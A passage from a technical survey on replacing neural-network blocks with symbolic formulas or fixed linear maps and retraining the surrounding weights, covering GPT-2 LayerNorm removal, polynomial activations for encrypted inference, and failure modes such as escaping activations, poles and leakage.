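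Training the rest of the network cannot correct every error in a fixed formula. The true Lorenz equations contain no products of more than two variables, but the fitted formulas include small cubic terms such as 0.01x₁x₂², and no linear change of coordinates turns a cubic formula into a quadratic one. At least part of the remaining error therefore comes from the formulas' shape, as it did with the straight line. The rest of the error might shrink with longer training, since 200 epochs at a low learning rate is a short run.

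Tan and colleagues do not report giving the original network equal extra training. It may have had little left to gain, because its training could stop once the loss no longer improved. But lowering the learning rate often improves the loss further even then. If another 200 epochs had reduced the original network's error to 7, for example, the recovered share would be 35% instead of 40%. A good control would be to freeze the original MLP and train the encoder in front of it on the same schedule.

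The missing control matters less for the hybrids' much lower error on the 200 new paths, because the untuned hybrid achieved this without extra training.

Tan and colleagues blame overfitting to the single training path, and also suggest that the MLP learns "piecewise heuristics that fail to generalize". In their results, the original's error was 8.22 on the half of the path used for training and 8.18 on the other half, so it had not just memorised the training half. But a long Lorenz path keeps returning to the same two lobes, so both halves cover much the same region, and random starting points may lie outside it.

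The MLP's units change negative numbers to zero, and Cranmer and colleagues point out that such networks continue in straight lines beyond their data. The Lorenz equations curve, and so do the fitted formulas, which are polynomials because of the operators the search could use. The hybrids may therefore owe much of their advantage to a good choice of operators. Training the original MLP on many paths from different starting points would show how much of the gap comes from the narrow training data.

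## Replacing blocks one at a time with retraining in between

The Lorenz experiment replaced a single block, and retraining recovered part of the lost accuracy. To replace several blocks, one can retrain the remaining weights after each replacement, which may correct one formula's errors before the next formula is added.

### The schedule

Suppose a network has three blocks and computes f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). The procedure works from front to back:

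1. Run the network on sample data, record the inputs and outputs of f₁, and fit a formula s₁ to them.
2. Put s₁ in place of f₁ and keep it fixed. Retrain the other two blocks, which become f₂′ and f₃′.
3. Run this hybrid on sample data, record the inputs and outputs of f₂′, and fit s₂ to the new recordings.
4. Put s₂ in place and retrain the last block, which becomes f₃″.
5. Fit s₃ to f₃″ and put it in place. The model is now s₃(s₂(s₁(x))) and has no weights left to retrain.

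The order matters because it determines whether a formula's inputs change after it is fitted. By the time the researcher fits s₂, everything before it is final, so the recordings come from the same inputs that s₂ will receive in the finished model. Working from back to front would mean fitting s₃ to inputs that then change with every later swap. Working from front to back also avoids the problem of wrong slopes, since the gradients for the blocks still in training never pass through a formula.

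Retraining can correct errors from earlier formulas, but not from the last one. Suppose each formula returns 90% of the right value, and each block passes such errors on in proportion. Without retraining, the output is 0.9³, or about 73%, of the right value. With retraining, f₂′ learns to scale up what it receives from s₁, and f₃″ does the same for s₂, but no block follows s₃, so the output is still 10% too small.

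The schedule may also make later blocks harder to fit than they were in the original model. By the end, f₃″ has to do what f₃ did and also compensate for errors in two formulas. Only s₁ describes a block of the original model, because retraining changed the other two blocks before formulas were fitted to them.

### Finding particle tracks

Physicists have tried this schedule on a network for the kind of detector used at the Large Hadron Collider. Charged particles leave "hits" as they cross the layers of a detector, and software has to work out which hits belong to the same track. This has to be very fast because the detectors see tens of millions of events per second and can store only about a thousand of those. FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire for a particular task, are some of the fastest hardware for this, but they run short of resources when a network has more than about 10,000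 parameters.

*Accelerating Graph-based Tracking Tasks with Symbolic Regression* (Soybelman, Schiavi and colleagues, 2024) replaced an entire 446,000-parameter network with formulas. The network was trained on about 400,000 events from a simplified simulation of an eight-layer detector. In each event, it had to find the track of the one fast particle among noise and hits from an average of 25 other collisions.

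The network has three blocks of roughly equal size. The embedding block turns the three coordinates of each hit into five numbers. The message-passing block sums these numbers over all the hits and uses the totals to update each hit's five numbers. The last block assigns each hit a point in a five-dimensional space. Training pulls the hits from the track together and pushes the background hits towards the origin, so a program can discard the hits near the origin and look for a cluster among the rest.

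Soybelman and colleagues ran PySR on 5,000 hits. Only 17% of the hits in their data came from the track, so they discarded background hits at random until the two kinds were equally common. Because they cared more about accuracy than brevity, they always chose the longest formula available, with a limit of 75 nodes for the first two blocks and 150 for the last. After each of the first two replacements, they retrained the rest of the network.

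| Blocks replaced | Weights left to retrain | Track hits kept | Background hits removed | Hit purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.3% | 93.9% | 96.8% |
| 1 | about 300,000 | 94.8% | 93.5% | 95.9% |
| 2 | about 150,000 | 92.7% | 93.0% | 94.9% |
| 3 | none | 85.5% | 71.1% | 83.3% |

Hit purity is the percentage of true track hits among the hits used in the final track fit, after further filtering. The first two replacements together lower it by 1.9 percentage points, and the third lowers it by another 11.6. The share of background hits that survive the clustering step rises from 7% to 29%.

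The all-formula model could still be useful as a rough filter. The next stage of the software tries every combination of three hits. There are about 13,000 combinations per event without a filter, 1,000 with the formulas and 100 with the original network. Soybelman and colleagues had not yet put the formulas on an FPGA or timed them there.

They blame the final drop on the lack of any later weights to correct the last formula's errors. In support, they report that replacing earlier blocks causes similar drops if the network isn't retrained. This is the most informative comparison in the study, but they mention it in a single sentence and give no figures.

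The last block may also be the hardest to fit. In the original network, it placed background hits so close to the origin that a cut-off radius of 0.05 worked best. As formulas replaced the blocks, the points became more scattered and the best radius grew to 0.2, 0.3 and then 0.4. Replacing only the last block of the original network would show how much of the damage comes from that block alone.

Retraining is still possible after the last replacement if the constants in the formulas can change, although Soybelman and colleagues write that it is impossible. Cranmer and colleagues refitted the constants in their all-formula model for this reason. Soybelman and colleagues instead suggest keeping a small neural network as the last block. That seems sensible when the aim is speed, since two-thirds of the weights would still be gone.

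### Fixing the curves in a Kolmogorov–Arnold network

The blocks are much smaller in a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, the type of network mentioned earlier that has an adjustable curve on each connection. One layer computes

y_j = Σ_i φ_ji(x_i),

where each φ is a curve with one input and one output. Fitting a formula to such a curve is far easier than fitting one to a feed-forward layer with 1,536 inputs. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, describe a version of the usual routine:

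1. Train the network with splines, which are flexible curves made of short pieces joined smoothly.
2. Prune units that contribute little and retrain. Repeat this a few times.
3. Compare each remaining curve with a library of named functions, which may be stretched and shifted, and replace it with the one that fits best.
4. Retrain the constants.

The example is y = sin x₁ + x₂². A trained network would typically have one curve shaped like a sine and another like a parabola. The third step should match each curve to its function, and the fourth should correct the constants in those functions.

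The weak point is the third step, because over a limited range many functions look alike. Between 1 and 2, for instance, x² differs by less than 0.012 from

3.125 · 1.96^(x−1) − 2.125.

A fitting program could easily choose the exponential if the learned curve had small errors. The two functions diverge quickly outside that range. At x = 4, the square is 16 and the exponential is about 21.4.

Sovrano and colleagues point out that an early mistake of this kind also distorts the inputs to later curves, which may then have to compensate for it. If they do, the network may never reach the true formula, even if every later choice looks reasonable.

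To fix this, they use retraining to help choose each function. They take the most important remaining curve, replace it with one candidate function from a library of 25, train the whole network for 100 steps and record the validation loss. Then they restore the old weights and try the next candidate. After testing all 25, they keep the one with the lowest loss and move on to another curve. This takes 2,500 training steps per curve, whereas an ordinary training stage in their experiments takes 200 steps for the whole network.

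They tested the method on ten physics equations, varying the network's width, the strength of the pruning penalty and the number of pruning rounds. Choosing functions in context gave the lowest median error on seven of the ten. In the most extreme case, it reduced the median error from 9.49 to 0.0212.

That figure overstates the method's benefit, because the best version also used curves built from Gaussian bumps instead of splines. The average errors over three random seeds, on the same equation at the standard settings, separate the effects of the two changes.

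| Type of curve | Functions chosen in isolation | Functions chosen in context |
|---|---|---|
| Splines | 107 | 0.072 |
| Gaussian bumps | 0.49 | 0.013 |

Choosing functions in context helps with both types of curve, but switching to Gaussian bumps removes most of the error even when functions are chosen in isolation. A network with Gaussian bumps and functions chosen in isolation had the lowest median error on the three equations where the in-context methods did not.

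Judging a function after retraining is also risky because the parts of the network that are still flexible can make up for a wrong function, as in the example of the cube. The method may therefore pick functions that the rest of the network can compensate for instead of the ones in the true equation. Sovrano and colleagues mainly report test error, which can't fully distinguish between the two.

### Taking normalisation out of GPT-2

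The best evidence on this kind of schedule in language models comes from normalisation layers. The GPT-2 models use a type called LayerNorm:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries in one token's list, and γ and β are learned. If σ were the same for every token, the operation would be a fixed linear map plus a constant. Researchers can therefore replace the layer with such a map by fixing σ at its average over some sample text. This is an easy case for a surrogate because the block already has a short formula and the replacement changes only one quantity in it.

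Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this for every normalisation layer in the smallest GPT-2. Making all the replacements at once destroyed the model. Its loss stayed far above 20 or stopped being a number at all, whereas random guessing would give a loss of about 10.8. Making them gradually worked. The most successful run began with 200 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, at about half a million tokens per step, and then followed this schedule:

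| Training step | What changes |
|---|---|
| 200–420 | Normalisation before the feed-forward layers, one layer every 20 steps |
| 440–660 | Normalisation before the attention queries and keys, one layer every 20 steps |
| 680–1,010 | Normalisation before the attention values, one layer every 30 steps |
| 1,040 | The final normalisation, just before the model's predictions |
| 1,060 | End-of-text tokens lose their separate constant |
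| 1,160 | The first token loses its separate constant |

The separate constants were needed because σ is much larger for those tokens. The order runs front to back within each type of layer, but the types take turns, so it doesn't exactly match the schedule described above. Because the value inputs were more sensitive, Heimersheim left them until after the queries and keys.

The finished model had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 3.095 for the original model. Heimersheim also fine-tuned an ordinary GPT-2 for the same number of steps, and its loss fell to 2.966. Removing normalisation therefore raised the loss by 0.034 relative to fine-tuning alone. Without this control, which the Lorenz experiment lacked, removing normalisation would have appeared to improve the model.

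Spreading the changes out helped up to a point. A run that made 36 of them together at step 50 recovered only to a loss of 3.130. Another run made no two changes at the same step and avoided large spikes in the loss, but its final loss of 3.006 was no better than the best run's.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and changed it in two ways. They recalculated the average σ from the current activations just before each replacement, which is the refitting step of the schedule. They also added a training penalty that pushes σ towards the same value for every token. This penalty makes the network suit the surrogate, so some of the co-adaptation here is deliberate.

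| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

These losses were measured on web text like that used for fine-tuning. The increases in loss are small, though further fine-tuning did not eliminate them. Training was delicate, and some runs diverged.

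### What the retrained GPT-2 models tell us about the originals

Results from Heimersheim and from Baroni and colleagues support the claim that GPT-2 can learn to do without normalisation layers. The original weights clearly rely on these layers, since, as Heimersheim notes, the model doesn't work at all with the constants in place and no fine-tuning. The results therefore don't support Heimersheim's broader conclusion that normalisation layers "do not play an important role in language modelling", or the similar conclusion that Baroni and colleagues reach.

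Baroni and colleagues found one function of normalisation in the original GPT-2. The model has a few "confidence neurons" in its last feed-forward layer, which affect the scores of all possible next tokens about equally. They seem to work by changing σ, the standard deviation that the final normalisation divides by. A larger σ shrinks all the scores, which makes the prediction less confident. Fixing any of the top three of these neurons at its average value raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation.

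That version was also more confident in general. The average entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely they spread probability, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The length of the first token's vector also changed, reaching about 3,600 in the models with LayerNorm but staying between 300 and 500 in the model without it.

One motive for removing normalisation was to make other interpretability tools more accurate, and the results were mixed. Direct logit attribution estimates how much one attention head contributes directly to the score of the next token. The exact method subtracts the head's output and recalculates the scores, which changes σ, the number normalisation divides by. The usual shortcut ignores that change. In the original GPT-2 Small, the shortcut's average error was 49% of the average effect. In the model without normalisation, the error was necessarily zero because σ was fixed.

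Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of copying an internal value from one run of the model into another. Its errors were about as large without LayerNorm, which many people had blamed for them. Other nonlinear parts of the network are probably responsible.

The version of GPT-2 XL without normalisation had an average loss of 130 on The Pile, a large and varied collection of text, although its median loss was close to the original's. Three of the 10,000 samples caused the high average. They contained characters that were missing from the fine-tuning text, such as a tab straight after a line break, and the loss on a single token reached as much as five million. Dividing by the true σ keeps the final list of numbers at a standard length, which limits how extreme the scores can get. Replacing σ with a constant removes that limit. The problem would not have shown up in the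 average loss on web text.

### Fading out all the blocks together

It may not be necessary to replace blocks one at a time. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, mix each normalisation layer with its linear replacement:

g · (normalised list) + (1 − g) · (list multiplied by fixed factors)

At the start, g is 1, so the model is unchanged. During training, g falls smoothly to 0 in all layers at the same time. The factors continue to train, so the replacements can adjust as the activations shift.

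Removing every normalisation layer in this way gave losses on web text of 3.069, 2.772, 2.623 and 2.531 for the four sizes of GPT-2. Two of these are slightly better than the losses of Baroni and colleagues' models, and two are slightly worse. It seems that the changes have to be gradual enough for the other weights to adapt, and that making them one at a time is only one way to do this. A researcher could fade from a feed-forward block to a formula in the same way, with g · f(h) + (1 − g) · s(h), although a formula with fixed constants could not adjust as these factors do.

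The last layer again needed special treatment, because without the final normalisation, training tends to keep making the model's token scores larger. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the model gives the right one a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. The loss is 0.31. Doubling both scores reduces it to 0.13, even though the model has learned nothing new. The final normalisation prevents this by cancelling any change in the length of the list. Kanavalau and colleagues therefore add a penalty that holds the length near a fixed target when the normalisation is removed.

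They found it more reliable to keep the final normalisation and remove only the others. GPT-2 XL then had a loss of 2.53 on The Pile, compared with 2.65 when the final normalisation was removed too. Removing normalisation therefore does not inevitably cause the very large losses that Baroni and colleagues found.

### Training around a frozen autoencoder

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained language models with a frozen sparse autoencoder inserted. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an internal list of numbers as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers use it because people can often tell what a direction stands for. Its dictionary consists of large learned tables, so it is not a formula. But it is an imperfect substitute that stays fixed while the model around it trains,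 so the results give some idea of how much retraining might help with a formula.

The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each table of weights W unchanged and adds a correction AB, the product of two narrow tables. Training changes only A and B. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, a correction of rank 8 has 16,000 trainable numbers, compared with a million in W.

Chen and colleagues also used a different training goal: they trained the altered model to match the original's output probabilities, which directly rewards behaving like the original. The GPT-2 models were trained to predict text, so part of their improvement came from additional training on that task.

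Inserting an autoencoder into a model raises its loss. In Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, training adapters on 15 million tokens removed 30 to 55% of that increase, although the loss got worse on 37% of tokens. The activations after the autoencoder moved slightly closer to those of the original model, which suggests that the adapters were mostly repairing the damage rather than finding a new way to do the task.

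Adapting only the layer right after the insert achieved 88% of the improvement that came from adapting all the later layers. If the same is true of formulas, retraining only the layer after each new formula could save a lot of computation.

Chen and colleagues also inserted several autoencoders into Llama-3.1-8B at once. Training then reduced the loss from 3.55 to 2.45 with three autoencoders and from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven. The model recovered well even with all seven present from the start, so a sudden change does not always prevent recovery.

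Tan and colleagues suggest retraining their Qwen hybrids with low-rank adaptation, but have not tried it. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* comes closest to testing this, though it used linear maps instead of formulas.

With ten blocks replaced, the Qwen model's perplexity was 30.52. If adapters removed 30 to 55% of the increase in loss, as the results for autoencoders suggest they might, perplexity would fall to roughly 17 to 22. To find out whether the formulas contributed to this recovery, the researchers would have to train the same adapters on a model that skips those ten blocks, since the adapters might recover just as much without the formulas.

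## How continued training goes wrong

Retraining usually lowers a hybrid's loss, but it can also make the hybrid unstable or hide that the formula no longer serves its purpose. Some failures are obvious because the loss jumps suddenly, but a hybrid can also fail while its loss is very low.

### Inputs leave the range where the formula fits

A formula is reliable only for inputs like those used to fit it, and training the layers before it changes its inputs. The best evidence on this problem comes from encrypted inference, in which a server runs a network on data it cannot read. The usual encryption scheme lets the server add and multiply encrypted numbers but not check whether one is negative. The server therefore can't compute ReLU, which changes negative numbers to zero, so researchers replace it with a polynomial.

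Between −2 and 2, the least-squares quadratic for ReLU is

p(x) = 0.1875 + 0.5x + 0.234x²,

which is never off by more than 0.19. At x = 10, however, it returns 28.6 instead of 10, and at x = −10 it returns 18.6 instead of 0. ReLU never grows faster than its input, whereas a polynomial of degree d eventually grows like xᵈ, so the error has no limit.

Depth makes this much worse. Suppose a network applies the same function again and again, with no weights in between. ReLU would leave a positive number unchanged, but the quadratic doesn't:

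| Starting value | After 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 5 layers | After 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.46 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 2.59 | 3.90 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 3.80 | 9.92 | 201 | 21 million |

For inputs above about 1.65, the output of the quadratic p is larger than its input, so a value can start inside the fitted range and still grow out of it over several layers. Once a value is large, each layer replaces it with about a quarter of its square. The gradients explode too, because the slope of p is about 95 at x = 201 and the backward pass multiplies the slopes of successive layers. Real networks have weights between these steps, which can slow the growth or speed it up. During training, the loss jumps by orders of magnitude or becomes NaN.

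In *Sisyphus*, Garimella, Jha and Reagen (2021) named this the escaping activation problem. They first swapped polynomials of degree 2 to 9 into trained image classifiers without retraining, searching for the best degree and fitting range for each network. Then they retrained with x² in place of ReLU. They trained one layer at a time to reproduce the output of the matching ReLU layer, keeping the earlier layers frozen, and then fine-tuned the whole network. A last version also rescaled the inputs to each x² using their minimum and maximum.

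The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The numbers in the networks' names give their approximate depth.

| Network | ReLU | Fitted polynomial, untuned | x², retrained layer by layer | The same, with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 90.5 | 8.5 | 82.2 | 82.9 |
| VGG16 | 92.8 | 13.3 | Diverged | 82.3 |
| ResNet18 | 93.2 | 13.6 | Diverged | 83.6 |
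| ResNet32 | 91.7 | 90.5 | Diverged | 56.9 |

Layer-by-layer retraining worked for networks of up to 11 layers. In deeper networks, small mismatches in the early layers grew until training diverged. Rescaling made training stable on every network, but some values went out of range again at test time, when the network used stored estimates of the minimum and maximum. Using the true minimum and maximum kept the activations close to those of the ReLU network. But computing a maximum is as hard under encryption as computing ReLU, so this brought back the problem that replacing ReLU was meant to avoid.

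ResNet32 is an exception, as the untuned hybrid nearly matched the original while the retrained one lost 35 points. The comparison isn't clean, because the untuned hybrid used a polynomial fitted to ReLU and the retrained one used x², which turns −3 into 9 where ReLU gives 0. Still, a well-chosen formula without retraining can perform better than a poor one after extensive retraining.

### Training the network to stay in range

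Later methods make staying in range part of the training goal. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023) introduced PILLAR, which its authors describe as the first method to train deep networks accurately with polynomials. PILLAR uses polynomials of degree 4. Chielle, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *PAPER*, got similar or better results with quadratics, which are cheaper to compute under encryption. Their training loss is

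classification loss + ζ · (1/L) Σ_l ‖z_l − clip(z_l)‖,

where z_l is the list of inputs to the polynomials in layer l, L is the number of layers, and clip moves any number outside −2 to 2 to the nearer end of that range. For the list (1, 3, −5), the excess is (0, 1, −3), so the penalty for that layer is √10, or about 3.2, before multiplying by ζ.

During training, the polynomial receives the clipped values, which prevents explosions while the weights are still adjusting. A clipped value stays the same when the weights change slightly, so it passes back no gradient, and clipping alone would not train the network to stay in range. The penalty uses the values before clipping, so its gradient pushes them back into range. Because the penalty is enormous at first, Chielle and colleagues raise ζ in steps over the first four epochs. They remove the clipping after training because the encrypted network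 can't perform it.

| Network, on CIFAR-10 | ReLU | PILLAR, degree 4 | PAPER, degree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 92.6 | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.6 | 93.3 | 93.7 |
| ResNet-20 | 94.8 | 91.0 | 94.1 |
| ResNet-32 | 95.2 | 92.2 | 93.9 |

The gap to ReLU on ResNet-32 is 1.4 points, compared with 35 for the retrained network in *Sisyphus*. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, it is 4.6 points. The penalty is essential. When Chielle and colleagues reduced ζ from 0.001 to 0.00001 or less, the accuracy of ResNet-18 fell to between 11 and 15%, close to guessing. Widening the range also lowered accuracy, which averaged 91.3% with a range of −10 to 10, compared with 93.5% for −2 to 2.

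These networks were trained with polynomials from the start, so the results do not show how well a ReLU network would recover after a swap. They do make it unlikely that low-degree polynomials are too weak for deep networks. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from networks designed around polynomials. Controlling how much each block adds to the running total, along with other changes, allowed networks of almost 200 layers to match or beat versions with ordinary activation functions.

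The formula can also change during training. *AutoPoly-HE* (2026) clips the inputs and trains the polynomial's coefficients together with the network's weights. This gives training another way to reduce the error, but the coefficients no longer describe the function that the polynomial replaced.

Li, Wu and Miao (2026), in *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference*, leave the weights alone and choose only the polynomial. In a two-class network with one hidden layer, replacing ReLU with αu² + βu + η makes the final score

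αQ(x) + βH(x) + constant,

where Q is a weighted sum of the squared inputs to the hidden units and H is a weighted sum of the inputs themselves. Each example is then a point (Q, H) on a plane. If a straight line separates the two classes predicted by the original network, some choice of α and β preserves every decision on those examples, even if the polynomial is a poor copy of ReLU. No weights change, so retraining can't cause drift. But the guarantee covers only the examples used to choose the polynomial, and the method handles only one replaced layer.

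### Staying in range on new data

A penalty during training acts only on the training data. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, tested how well measured ranges hold for new inputs. They recorded the ranges inside a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, then gave it digits from another collection, USPS. About 5.2% of the new images pushed at least one value out of range. In a larger network that classifies photographs, no unaltered image from a new test set did so, but 46.7% did after the researchers searched for small rotations and slight noise that would push values out of range.

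Kern and colleagues' remedy is to prove a range for each layer's inputs instead of measuring one. Working from front to back, they calculate limits that the inputs can't exceed for any permitted image, allowing for the errors of earlier polynomials, and fit the next polynomial to that range. Accuracy hardly changed on three of the four networks and fell from 77.3% to 75.1% on the largest. They did not retrain the networks. Retraining would change the weights that the proof depends on, so they would have to calculate the ranges again.

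A wider range also needs a more complicated formula. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, measured the ranges in the language model Llama 3 8B and widened them by a factor of 1.2. In the bound they use, the polynomial degree needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the width of the range. Even with an allowed error of 0.02, their polynomials for SiLU, the smooth function in the model's feed-forward blocks, had an average degree of 23. A computer can handle a polynomial of that degree, but it is far too long for a formula that people are supposed to read.

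Rotating the inputs can narrow their range without changing what the network computes, because the neighbouring weights can undo the rotation. For example, one rotation turns the list (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). Fan and colleagues use such rotations because a few entries in a language model's internal lists are much larger than the rest. Rotation has a serious drawback for an interpretable surrogate, because it makes each input to the formula a mixture of many original entries.

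Without encryption, the simplest safeguard is to keep the clipping in the finished model. *NLI* (2026) does this for approximations of the nonlinear functions in language models. At most 0.1% of values fell outside −150 to 150, and clipping them had a negligible effect on accuracy. But rare values can matter, as the suspected cause of the failure in layer 1 of the Qwen model suggests. Clipped inputs also pass back no gradient, so a penalty like the one in *PAPER* is still useful during retraining.

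A block's inputs can shift even before any weight has changed. SymTorch records them in evaluation mode, but people normally train networks in training mode. The inputs can differ between the two modes if the network uses dropout or batch normalisation. In training mode, dropout randomly sets some numbers to zero and scales up the rest, doubling them at a dropout rate of 50%, while batch normalisation rescales values using averages over the current batch. Recording the block's inputs in both modes and fitting the formula to a range that covers both would reduce this mismatch, as would keeping these layers in evaluation mode during retraining.

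### Poles and steep slopes

A formula that contains a division can fail without its inputs moving far. SymTorch includes 1/x among its default operators, so a search can easily return something like

s(h) = 1/(h − 0.5).

This formula has a pole at h = 0.5, where it divides by zero. If the recorded inputs ran from 1 to 3, the outputs fell from 2 to 0.4 and nothing looked wrong.

Suppose retraining shifts one input from 1 to 0.6, while the correct output is still 2. The formula now returns 10, and its slope is −100. With a loss of half the squared error, the gradient is 8 × (−100) = −800. At a learning rate of 0.01, a trainable constant added to the input rises by 8, which moves the input from 0.6 to 8.6. The formula returns 0.12 there and is nearly flat. The next step therefore moves the input back by only about 0.0003, and the network will take thousands of steps to leave this flat region.

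The training curve would show a sudden spike followed by a long plateau. If an input crosses the pole, the formula's output also jumps from a huge positive number to a huge negative one. Average loss can be a poor warning because most inputs may be far from the pole until the step that causes the damage.

Limiting the size of each gradient is an easy precaution. With a limit of 1, the constant in the example would rise by only 0.01. But the formula would still return extreme values near the pole, so it is safer to remove the pole. One way is to exclude division from the search, though this makes laws such as 1/r² hard to find. Another is to use a denominator that can't reach zero, such as 1 + Q(h)², as in MorphingNet.

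A safe denominator prevents division by zero but not steep slopes. The formula 1/(1 + (100h)²) is defined for every h, yet falls from 1 to 0.5 as h moves from 0 to 0.01. *Rational Neural Networks have Expressivity Advantages* (2026) describes a related problem in networks whose activation functions are ratios of trainable polynomials. Batch normalisation makes the inputs to these functions vary randomly between batches, and both the polynomials and the safe denominators can amplify the variation. Freezing a formula's constants removes one source of instability, but a steep frozen formula still amplifies noise in its inputs.

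This problem could not have arisen in the retraining experiment on the Lorenz system, because its formulas contained only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The search for the Qwen surrogates allowed 1/x, but nobody retrained the resulting hybrids. These experiments therefore do not show how often poles disrupt retraining in practice.

### The trainable part takes over

If the surrounding layers are flexible enough, they can also learn during retraining to perform the computation meant for the formula, like the layer that learned to compute a cube in the earlier example. The loss is then very low, but the formula explains little of what the model does.

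Researchers who combine physics equations with neural networks face the same problem. Takeishi and Kalousis (2021), in *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling*, illustrate it with a pendulum. They supply the formula for gravity's effect and let a neural network learn the rest, such as friction. Suppose the true acceleration is

−4 sin θ − 0.5v,

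where θ is the pendulum's angle and v is how fast the angle changes. The hybrid computes −p sin θ + g(θ, v), where p is an adjustable constant and g is the network. With p = 4, the network has to learn only the friction, −0.5v. With p = 1, it can learn −3 sin θ − 0.5v instead, and the total is exactly the same. Even p = 0 works, with the network computing everything. Prediction error can't distinguish between these cases, so training may settle on any of them. A typical symptom would be accurate predictions with a physical constant that is wrong or changes from one training run to the next.

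Takeishi and Kalousis add a penalty for the difference between the full model's predictions and those of a "physics-only" version, in which a simple baseline replaces the network. In the pendulum example, the baseline is zero, and the penalty amounts to keeping g small. If sin θ and v are uncorrelated, the average of g² is

(p − 4)² · average(sin² θ) + 0.25 · average(v²),

which is smallest at the correct value, p = 4. A second penalty helps to ensure that the part of the model that estimates p from data keeps its physical meaning.

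They report better results on synthetic and real data, and more reliable predictions beyond the range of the training data. The second result is more relevant here, because there is no particular reason to expect a network that had absorbed the physics to extrapolate well. But the penalty favours the solution in which the formula accounts for as much of the behaviour as possible, and that may not be the true one. If a spring added another −1 sin θ to the acceleration, the penalty would push p towards 5, and p would no longer describe gravity alone. The penalty also has to be weak enough for the network to learn effects that the formula misses.

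In a transformer, later layers can bypass a formula because the residual stream gives them the formula's input h as well as its output s(h). Suppose they compute w · s(h) + g(h), where w and g are trainable. A flexible enough g can compensate for any change in w, so w can shrink to zero without raising the loss. A short retraining run probably leaves much of the formula's contribution in place, since w starts at a useful value, but the loss does not guarantee this. Checking requires a separate test, such as removing the formula after retraining.

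Limiting what can change reduces the risk. The linear encoder in the Lorenz experiment could not have learned the MLP's nonlinear computation, and low-rank adapters leave less room for a takeover than full retraining. Another option is to penalise changes in the block's inputs, for example by adding

λ · ‖E′(x) − E(x)‖²

to the loss, where E and E′ are the layers before the block in the original and the retrained model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This would discourage the earlier layers from taking over and also help to keep the inputs in the fitted range. It would not stop later layers from bypassing the formula. The layer-by-layer matching in *Sisyphus* is a stricter version of the same idea, and its failure in deeper networks is a warning that small mismatches can still add up.

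### Extra information passing through the formula

A formula can stay in use while its meaning changes. Concept bottleneck models have a similar problem, known as leakage. These models score human-named concepts, such as "has black wings", and then predict the answer from those scores alone, so that people can follow how the scores lead to the answer.

Suppose the model must tell crows from ravens, which both have black wings. If the two steps train together, the first may learn to give crows a "black wings" score of 0.91 and ravens a score of 0.93. The second can then separate the species with a cut-off at 0.92. By the usual standard, the concept scores are perfect, because every bird with black wings has a score close to 1. But the "black wings" score now also carries information about the species.

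A fixed formula can carry hidden information in the same way. If s(h) = 0.6h, for example, an earlier layer can encode almost anything in small differences in h, and a later layer can decode it from the output. The meaning of the formula's input and output then changes, even though the formula stays the same.

Rounding each concept score to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.93. It also helps to train the steps separately, so that the first learns to match human labels and the second learns from those labels instead of the first step's scores. Both remedies can reduce accuracy if leakage was supplying information that the task needs and the named concepts leave out. Rounding also doesn't suit most symbolic surrogates, because their inputs are continuous. For these, freezing the layers before the formula is more practical, since it prevents those layers from learning a new way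 to encode information.

### Recovery on narrow data

Retraining improves the model on the text or images used for retraining, but the loss does not penalise damage to its other abilities. Suppose a formula returns a value that is 0.2 too high on news articles and 0.2 too low on computer code. If researchers retrain only on news, a later layer can learn to subtract 0.2, which removes the error on news but doubles the error on code to 0.4. Measured on news alone, the model appears to have recovered fully, but the average squared error over both kinds of text has risen from 0.04 to 0.08.

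The experiments described earlier that replaced parts of language models with formulas did not directly measure this effect, because the researchers did not retrain the models around the formulas. The closest evidence comes from the version of GPT-2 XL without normalisation layers, which did well on web text but failed badly on a few unusual samples from The Pile. Similarly, training language models around sparse autoencoders lowered the average loss but raised the loss on many individual tokens.

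The obvious remedy is to retrain on a broader mixture of data. In the example, an equal mixture of news and code would leave the later layer's constant at zero, because the two errors pull it in opposite directions. Training the hybrid to match the original model's output probabilities may also help, but only on the kinds of input in the training data. Fine-tuning the original model on the same narrow data for the same number of steps can help identify the cause. If the original loses the same abilities, the narrow data is probably the cause, and a different formula is unlikely to help.

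## Whether the formula explains the original network

A hybrid can work well, before or after retraining, even if its formula gives a wrong picture of how the original network works. People who say that a formula "explains" a block may mean any of these claims:

- On some set of inputs, the formula gives nearly the same outputs as the block.
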